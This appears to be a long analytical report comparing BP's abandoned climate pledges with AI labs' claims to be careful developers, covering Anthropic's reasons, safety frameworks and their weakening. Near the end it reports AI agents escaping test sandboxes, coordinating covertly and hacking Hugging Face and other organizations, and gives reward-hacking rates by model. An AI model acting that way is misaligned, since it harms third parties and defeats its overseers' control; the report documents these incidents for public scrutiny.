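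BP did not keep its pledge to cut oil and gas production. In February 2023, after a year of high oil and gas prices, it reduced the planned cut to 25 percent. Bernard Looney, the chief executive, left later that year, and in February 2025 his successor, Murray Auchincloss, announced what BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) calls a fundamental reset. Bradley quotes a Reuters report that BP now aimed to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030, compared with 2.36 million in 2024.

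BP also cut its spending on cleaner energy to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year, $5 billion less than it had planned, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *BP transitions back, ramps up oil and gas spending*. Oil and gas production would take about 75 percent of its investment, or $10.5 billion a year according to *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*, by the shareholder campaign group ACCR. BP would therefore spend five to seven times as much on producing oil and gas as on cleaner energy. TerraDaily reported that it also dropped its targets for cutting emissions.

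The retreat has continued under Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026. She put BP's American biogas business up for sale, according to Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). In the third quarter BP wrote $3.89 billion off the value of its assets, mainly in the transition businesses. In the same results, reported in RTTNews' *BP Q3 RC Profit Climbs, Updates FY26 Production View* (2026), BP forecast slightly lower oil and gas production in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of disruption in the Middle East. Its output was therefore still falling after it had dropped its target of cutting production. O'Neill was due to present a new strategy in New York on 15 December.

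### Did investors punish a sincere leader?

One explanation is that BP meant what it said in 2020 but investors kept it from following through. BP's shares had lagged behind those of its main rivals for years. Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change course, built a stake of about 5 percent and wanted BP to concentrate on oil and gas. If this explanation is right, a careful firm can give up its commitments because its owners can get better returns elsewhere. AI labs with outside investors may face the same pressure.

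The timing supports only part of this. BP first weakened the pledge in 2023, two years before news of Elliott's stake. The write-downs suggest that BP paid too much for some of its clean businesses, and shareholders can object to a bad investment without objecting to its purpose. BP was also still paying for Deepwater Horizon, and in December 2026 it set up a $6.1 billion trust for the remaining payments, according to RTTNews' *Bp Sets Up $6.1 Bln Trust To Cover Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026). The spill may have caused some of the weakness that investors blamed on the green strategy.

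Investors also disagreed about what BP should do. At its annual meeting in April 2026, the board asked shareholders to cancel two earlier resolutions that obliged the company to report on its climate strategy. City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM* reports that Legal & General, one of BP's largest shareholders, was "deeply concerned" about the change of direction. The proposal needed 75 percent of the vote and got about 47 percent, according to Boursorama's *Stratégie climat*. Wilson (2026), in *BP's AGM votes*, warns against reading the meeting as a rejection of BP's strategy, because many investors were angry that the board had blocked another climate resolution without properly explaining why.

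The vote shows how a commitment device can work. BP's directors dropped the output target on their own, but they needed a three-quarters majority to remove the reporting duties, which shareholders had made binding. Those duties only required disclosure, so they did not protect the target.

The other explanation, that the brand cost BP little, fits the Browne years much better. Investors did not punish Browne for his climate policy. Profits rose fivefold during his 12 years in charge, and his peers several times voted him Britain's most admired business leader. BP gained a reputation for responsibility from emission cuts that saved it money, while it expanded in the deepwater Gulf. The 2020 pledge would have cost BP a lot, and BP first weakened it when high prices raised the value of the oil it had promised not to produce.

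## How do AI labs argue that safety-minded developers should be at the frontier?

The founders of several AI labs gave the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a reason for starting their companies. They argued that somebody was going to build AGI, that it could be catastrophic, and that people who worried about this should therefore be among the first to build it. Oil and tobacco companies, by contrast, began to talk about responsibility after their products had done harm for decades.

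### Each lab as the answer to another

DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010, tried to develop AI carefully as part of a larger company. When Google bought it in January 2014, newspapers reported that the founders had insisted on a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the work. Google never named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board restrained the work.

OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He did not explain why Google would be worse. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

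In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

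A firm that only wants the most careful developer to win should be willing to lose to a more careful rival, but few firms say they are. OpenAI's charter does promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this promise amounts to having no enmity toward a careful rival, which removes the reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI kept the power to decide which projects counted as safety-conscious and how close they were, much as DuPont kept the power to decide what counted as reputable evidence about ozone.

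In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published new principles, which no longer contain the promise, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI had earlier dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

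Altman may have had a principled reason to abandon the clause. He wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Uniting behind a single project would concentrate the technology instead. OpenAI's *Our principles* adds that the company must be ready to update its positions as it learns more. Still, OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, when no such rival was close. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* judges that by September 2026 the frontier belonged mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the promise had become harder to keep.

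Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the founders "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He called the years since then "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It would be a poor experiment because each company affects the other. Comparing them would understate the good Anthropic did if OpenAI copied its precautions, and would hide the harm if OpenAI hurried to keep up.

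Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and then fallen out with it, started xAI in 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman in 2023. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

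Distrust of one lab has repeatedly led people to found another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original lab has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each later founder correctly claims to run a lab half as risky as the one before. Four labs would then carry risks of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 percent. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.7 percent, nearly double what it was with one lab. To bring the total back to 2 percent, the newcomers would have to influence the original lab enough to cut its risk to about 0.26 percent.

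Anthropic's founders can reply that their distrust of the previous lab is informative because they had seen it from the inside. They might have made that lab more careful by staying, but Amodei says its leaders weren't listening. Insider testimony now also counts against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes him accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

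### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's founding idea, as Amodei (2026) states it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that AI would be less dangerous overall if the company built it carefully and shared what it learned than if the company had never existed. This is a complete stewardship claim that can be tested, and Anthropic and its chief executive have supported it with four separate reasons.

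| Anthropic's reason | Premise it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | The activity will continue without the firm | Would it come as soon? |
| Safety research needs frontier models | The safety gains exceed the added harm | Must the researchers' own company build and sell them? |
| A leader can start a race to the top | Leading changes how others behave | Does it also make them faster? |
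| Governments listen to a leader | Leading changes how others behave | Does the advice serve the public or the firm? |

None of the four reasons shows that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, or that it will stay careful when care becomes expensive.

In 2023 Anthropic argued that powerful AI was coming anyway, because the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year and models improved predictably as they grew. Several of its founders had worked out these "scaling laws" in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's first very large language model. Rapid progress did continue. But the founders' research had also shown competitors that they could get better models by spending more, so the founders helped create the trend that Anthropic cited.

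Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because laws change which uses of a technology are profitable. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, its timing may not be fixed. If one company's entry brought it forward from 2035 to 2033, everyone else would have two fewer years to prepare.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, partly because the most serious problems may appear only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods don't work on small models, and researchers need to see how the others change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will come only from work on large models. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model is not enough, since researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it.

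This argument is a good reason to work close to the frontier, but it doesn't require leading. At first, Anthropic didn't try to lead. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, but by 2026 it was competing for the lead.

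Outsiders also can't use the argument to decide which lab to trust. OpenAI, whose leadership Anthropic's founders had rejected, wrote the same year that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

If outside researchers could work inside AI labs, there would be less need for a separate safety-focused company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give evaluators from independent organizations the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not provided all of it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. To that extent, Anthropic was right that researchers who depend on another company's model will see only what that company chooses to show them.

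**A leader can start a race to the top.** Amodei expects Anthropic's conduct to spread through its publications, as well as through the pressure that recruits put on rival employers. Other companies can adopt its safety techniques, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He says this works better from the front, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz starts from this concession and argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run its race to the top, and that competitors can respond by joining both races.

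The value of the bargain depends on how good the practices at the "top" are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so he considers it a poor trade to persuade others to adopt them while everyone goes faster. He attributes the disagreement to different views of how hard the problem is. People who think competent, conscientious engineering can make AI safe have good reason to admire Anthropic, while people who think the problem requires far more than that can consider it the best available lab and still insufficient.

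*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) suggests a test that compares how fast rivals acquire new capabilities with how fast they adopt safety practices. Dubach judged that capabilities were spreading faster by May 2026. Even a rival with a similar safety policy may have written it because of pressure from regulators rather than because of Anthropic.

**Governments listen to leading companies.** A company that builds frontier models has evidence and technical credibility that an advocacy group lacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits must rouse before an army cuts down his forest. Someone has to warn slow governments about a fast technology, and the people building it are likely to notice the danger first.

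However, governments can listen to a lab without doing what it asks. Dubach reports that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" when the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the department in March 2026. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown that September.

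Karpf worries that Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, since it wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. A sincere leader would ask for the same thing, because a law that brings rivals up to its own standard makes the industry safer. Anthropic's stance on rules that would go against its interests is more revealing. Amodei wrote in November that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. But a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's, which Mowshowitz had examined the month before, would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than no bill.

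### Why trust this lab to stay careful?

Matuschak, a software researcher, read Anthropic's 2023 statement soon after it appeared and found it unpersuasive, objecting in *Anthropic* that the company had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all be under enormous pressure to accelerate. The company also hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei has since answered the objection about other labs with his account of the race to the top, but the one about incentives is harder to answer.

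Matuschak's notes include a comment by Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum. Habryka thought that Anthropic's plan amounted to "we are the good guys". He didn't think such a plan was doomed, but he thought it depended on trusting the company's leaders. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than he could have judged that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had invested in Anthropic before his fraud came to light. Without that trust, he argued, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

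Dubach offers evidence that the leaders are sincere. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei Altman's job or a merger of the two companies, and Amodei declined. Dubach thinks no other signal of sincerity would have required him to give up more. The refusal does suggest that he wasn't simply after the most powerful position. On Anthropic's own theory, though, accepting might have put the more careful team in charge of the leading lab and left one fewer lab in the race. He may have doubted that he would really control a company whose staff were threatening to leave.

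Staying at the frontier also takes a lot of money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021 and $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times, when Anthropic filed to list its shares, it disclosed agreements to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Its revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Even at the faster pace revenue had reached by the end of July, these payments would take more than half of it. A company with such bills can't easily stop selling its best model for half a year. SpaceXAI is also a competitor, so part of what Anthropic earns at the frontier helps pay for another lab there.

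Anthropic's defense resembles PMI's argument that cigarette profits must pay for the move away from cigarettes. The company argues that without commercial success there would be no careful lab at the frontier. This argument is sound if the money improves safety more than the competition harms it, but it also justifies almost any profitable decision. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei's January 2026 warning that the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus" on the risk of AI systems acting on their own. "I believe the only solution is legislation," Amodei wrote. If he is right, the good character of a lab's leaders won't be enough, even at Anthropic.

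Amodei also promises, much as cigarette executives did, that if Anthropic came to believe that AI can't be built safely, "we would stop". In 2023, Anthropic went further and described what it would do in a pessimistic scenario, where safety turns out to be essentially unsolvable. It would gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI. But it warned that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The company would therefore have to recognize the danger while its models still seemed to behave well and its customers still wanted them. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice in time and stop.

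### Asking everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

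He still thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that using an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Every frontier lab would admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, who could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that labs should set standards together while governments work on laws, because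 passing laws takes time.

The proposal weakens the premise that AI development will continue regardless. Anthropic had always treated the race as something it had to join, but its chief executive was now saying that a few companies could choose how fast it went. Altman agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. The heads of four labs had thus endorsed going slower, after years in which each lab could point to the others as its reason to hurry.

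Governments became the main obstacle. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. Alberto reports that Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. So the premise that AI development will continue may still hold, but the labs can no longer base it on their rivals' recklessness alone.

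The proposal also makes Anthropic's own speed harder to justify. If an extra year now could greatly reduce the risk, then a company that shortens the race by a year does comparable harm. Amodei's point about bacteria answers this objection only for the early period, since in his view losing a month in 2022 did little harm. Anthropic moved toward the front later, after models had become capable enough to learn from.

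Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Amodei's own description supports part of this, since he says a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that applied to every lab would keep the leading companies ahead. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a model for the evaluators, work inside banks only because the government requires it.

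The prospect of profit makes Amodei's support for a common rule easier to believe but his preferred details more suspect, as it did with DuPont's support for a treaty on CFCs. Asking for a rule while declining to stop alone isn't hypocritical, though, because in Gan's scenario one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would.

By November, Amodei was proposing legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these rules voluntarily. Under this version of the claim, a careful leader is useful mainly because it can help bring about rules that bind everyone, including itself. It does not need to build the most powerful AI first, and its own carefulness would matter less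 if the rules passed.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but this would not apply to a pause that included them. His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, competition is only part of Anthropic's case for building powerful AI, and the company would want to build it even if everyone else agreed to stop, because it judges the benefits to be worth the danger.

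## Have safety-focused AI labs raised the industry's standards?

If Amodei is right about a race to the top, Anthropic's rivals should adopt its safety practices sooner or more fully than they would have otherwise. Safety frameworks are the best test of this, because Anthropic clearly had one first. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025. In all, GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

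### Did rivals copy Anthropic's framework?

All the frameworks link dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, to required safeguards. They differ more in how precise their thresholds are and in who can stop a release. The weaknesses and grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies in July.

| Company | First framework | Distinctive rule | Main weakness | Grade for framework |
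|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Until 2026, pause if safeguards aren't ready | Thresholds aren't numerical | B- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | "High" capability triggers extra safeguards | Leaders can override the safety advisory group | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | New tests when an update adds meaningful capabilities | No clear body can halt a release against executives' wishes | C |
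| Meta | February 2025 | Detailed account of how threats could arise | No way to audit the framework | C- |
| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February | No release if a model lies too often on a set test | Crossing a threshold doesn't trigger safeguards | D |

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of copying, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and no law or treaty required it. But Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he developed and pitched the idea for such frameworks in 2023 with METR, an independent group that tests AI models. OpenAI might therefore have adopted one even if Anthropic had not.

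Government pressure explains the later frameworks better than the example of safety-focused labs does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American labs promised world leaders that they would have safety frameworks in place by February 2025 and follow them. Google DeepMind published its framework that month. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month that was largely placeholders.

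The labs also face similar risks, and each might have written a framework for that reason alone. But the institute found that Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also build advanced models, had not published full frameworks. Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to publish its framework sooner and gave governments something concrete to ask for in Seoul. Meta and xAI seem to have published theirs more to meet a deadline.

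Anthropic may have had more influence through legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies all build on the labs' own frameworks. Karnofsky has found that governments are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. If so, Anthropic helped create a practice that binds rivals who would not have copied it voluntarily.

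However, these laws leave companies to write most of the rules themselves. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that SB 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill but did not submit its detailed RSP to comply with it, so that policy remains voluntary. Just before the law took effect, the company instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. This framework is legally binding but vague, since it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

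A framework reduces a rival's hazard only if the rival follows it, and Gallagher describes three cases where this is doubtful:

- **OpenAI** classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, which should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
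- **Google** released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode the same month that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, from 31.1 to 84.6 percent. It pointed to the earlier model's safety evaluations, although its framework requires new ones after a material improvement. Google later said that it had run additional tests.
- **xAI** promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

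No outside body could settle any of these disputes before the models went on sale. Anthropic's rivals had adopted the form of its policy, but each still interpreted its own rules.

### What the graders found

The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, so it is not neutral, but it left the grading to seven outside experts. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Each expert graded companies against an absolute standard in the areas they knew well, and the institute averaged their grades.

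Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Every other company scored below 1, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, where the panel credited its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers.

Anthropic's advantage was largest in governance and also clear in how openly it shares information with the public. It had little or no advantage in "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ there, and Google DeepMind got a D. Anthropic's founders gave this danger as their reason for starting the company, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts against it "entirely inadequate".

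The index relies mainly on what companies publish, so it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Companies also earn points for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a careful company that disagreed with the institute could lose points. Still, the gaps between the leaders and companies such as xAI are too large for these flaws to explain.

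Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in winter 2025, only Meta improved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade, and the other four fell. If Anthropic were raising the industry's standards, the other companies' grades should have been rising. The institute had added indicators for military use and safety incidents, which may have lowered some grades. But in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios also interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

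Academic researchers found a similar decline in openness. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and effects after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from harder questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic ranked in the middle with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic therefore seems unusually open about its safety work but not about how it builds its models.

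### How much did Anthropic speed up the race?

Any improvement in standards must be weighed against how much Anthropic and its founders sped up the industry. Some of that acceleration came before the company existed, when several of its founders led the training of GPT-3. In a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that the lead would give researchers time to make the models safe. He proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a project using a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues favored a more gradual approach.

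The lead did not last. After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same. Most of those managers held back until ChatGPT became hugely popular in late 2022. Hao concludes that before then, no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend so heavily on scaling.

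If Hao is right, the premise that the activity would continue anyway was weaker in 2019 than Anthropic's future founders believed. Large language models would probably still have come, since Google had invented the underlying method and some of its researchers wanted to scale it up, but they might have come years later. We can't count their earlier arrival as an effect of Anthropic's presence, because the company did not yet exist. But it does count against the founders' judgment of what was inevitable, which they relied on again when they started Anthropic.

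People also dispute what Anthropic promised. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier. As Branwen understood it, the company would build models near the frontier for research but release only the second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to move first. The first two generations of Claude fit this description. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier.

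Some Anthropic employees say this was never an explicit commitment, only a description of the company's priorities at the time. Anthropic's 2023 public statement partly supports them, since it promised to be thoughtful about showing new capabilities without ruling it out. But two people separately reached the same understanding, and it is unlikely that both imagined it. Whoever is right, outsiders cannot enforce a promise made only in private conversations.

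Anthropic is now one of the leading AI developers. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. It had also committed to about $265.6 billion of purchases over up to 20 years, roughly eight years of revenue at its early 2026 rate.

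This growth does not prove that Anthropic made AI arrive sooner, because customers might have bought the same services from OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic has not displaced OpenAI, its main rival, from the frontier, so the industry has one more company with the money and the need to train the next model quickly.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a model able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one year in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and then only while it believes its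 lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors have such models under control and it does not.

The old policy also had an escape clause. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI explains that the important change is the starting point, which used to be strong safeguards that Anthropic would weaken if others did not match them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

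Two conditional promises can sound equally reasonable but lead to different results. Suppose three factories share a river. If each installs a filter and promises to remove it only if the others refuse to follow, the river starts out clean. If each promises to install a filter once the other two have, nobody installs one.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives several reasons for the change. The most persuasive is that a company may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that if the company had paused during that time, outsiders would probably have thought it was raising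 a false alarm.

He also saw no way to put the next set of safeguards in place within two years without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years, because they would have required protecting models from theft by hostile states. He expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also felt pressure under the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

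Karnofsky credits the old policy with real achievements. Many teams had to cooperate to make Claude resist attempts to extract weapons advice, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public goal. He wants more goals that are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better by chasing a personal record than a world record. The new policy therefore includes a public roadmap of safety goals. It also requires a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, including important models it uses only internally. By April 2026, Anthropic said it had met two of the roadmap's goals: launching certain research projects and writing an internal report.

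The critics mainly object that the pledge failed just when it began to matter. In July 2024, Gallagher recalls, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate a costly pause. The index's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one complaint was that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

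Anthropic's example can therefore lower standards as well as raise them. GovAI worries that companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. The index doesn't establish whether the other three were following Anthropic, and some may have acted independently. But a standard-setting firm should expect rivals to notice when it weakens its commitments, especially if doing so saves money.

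GovAI was initially negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. It had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and it prefers honesty about that to a promise the company would break. It also likes a new commitment to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if doing so costs Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor. But it thinks Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as promising a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. GovAI adds that if only common rules can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for them.

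Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute puts more blame on the companies. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the labs had stalled regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". This is too strong if applied to Anthropic alone, since it supported SB 53. But critics accuse it of lobbying in 2024 against parts of a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state act before harm occurred.

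### Did the careful lab have fewer accidents?

*AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

OpenAI had the larger incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the test was scored.

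Anthropic's incidents were smaller but went undisclosed for longer. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI was also slow to catch its own agents, and worked out that they were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack only four days after Hugging Face made it public on 16 July.

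Neither record tells us whose models are more likely to break out, because we don't know how many such tests each lab ran. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, offers rates measured under the same conditions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Gray Swan's tests covered 25 scenarios:

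| Model | Company | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Anthropic did much better than Google or xAI on this test but slightly worse than OpenAI. On attacks that hide malicious instructions in a document or web page, Google's newest models did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent, with Anthropic's close behind.

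The labs' responses to the intrusions are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent bypassed internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a pause in all other tool-using training, testing and operation of its most capable models.

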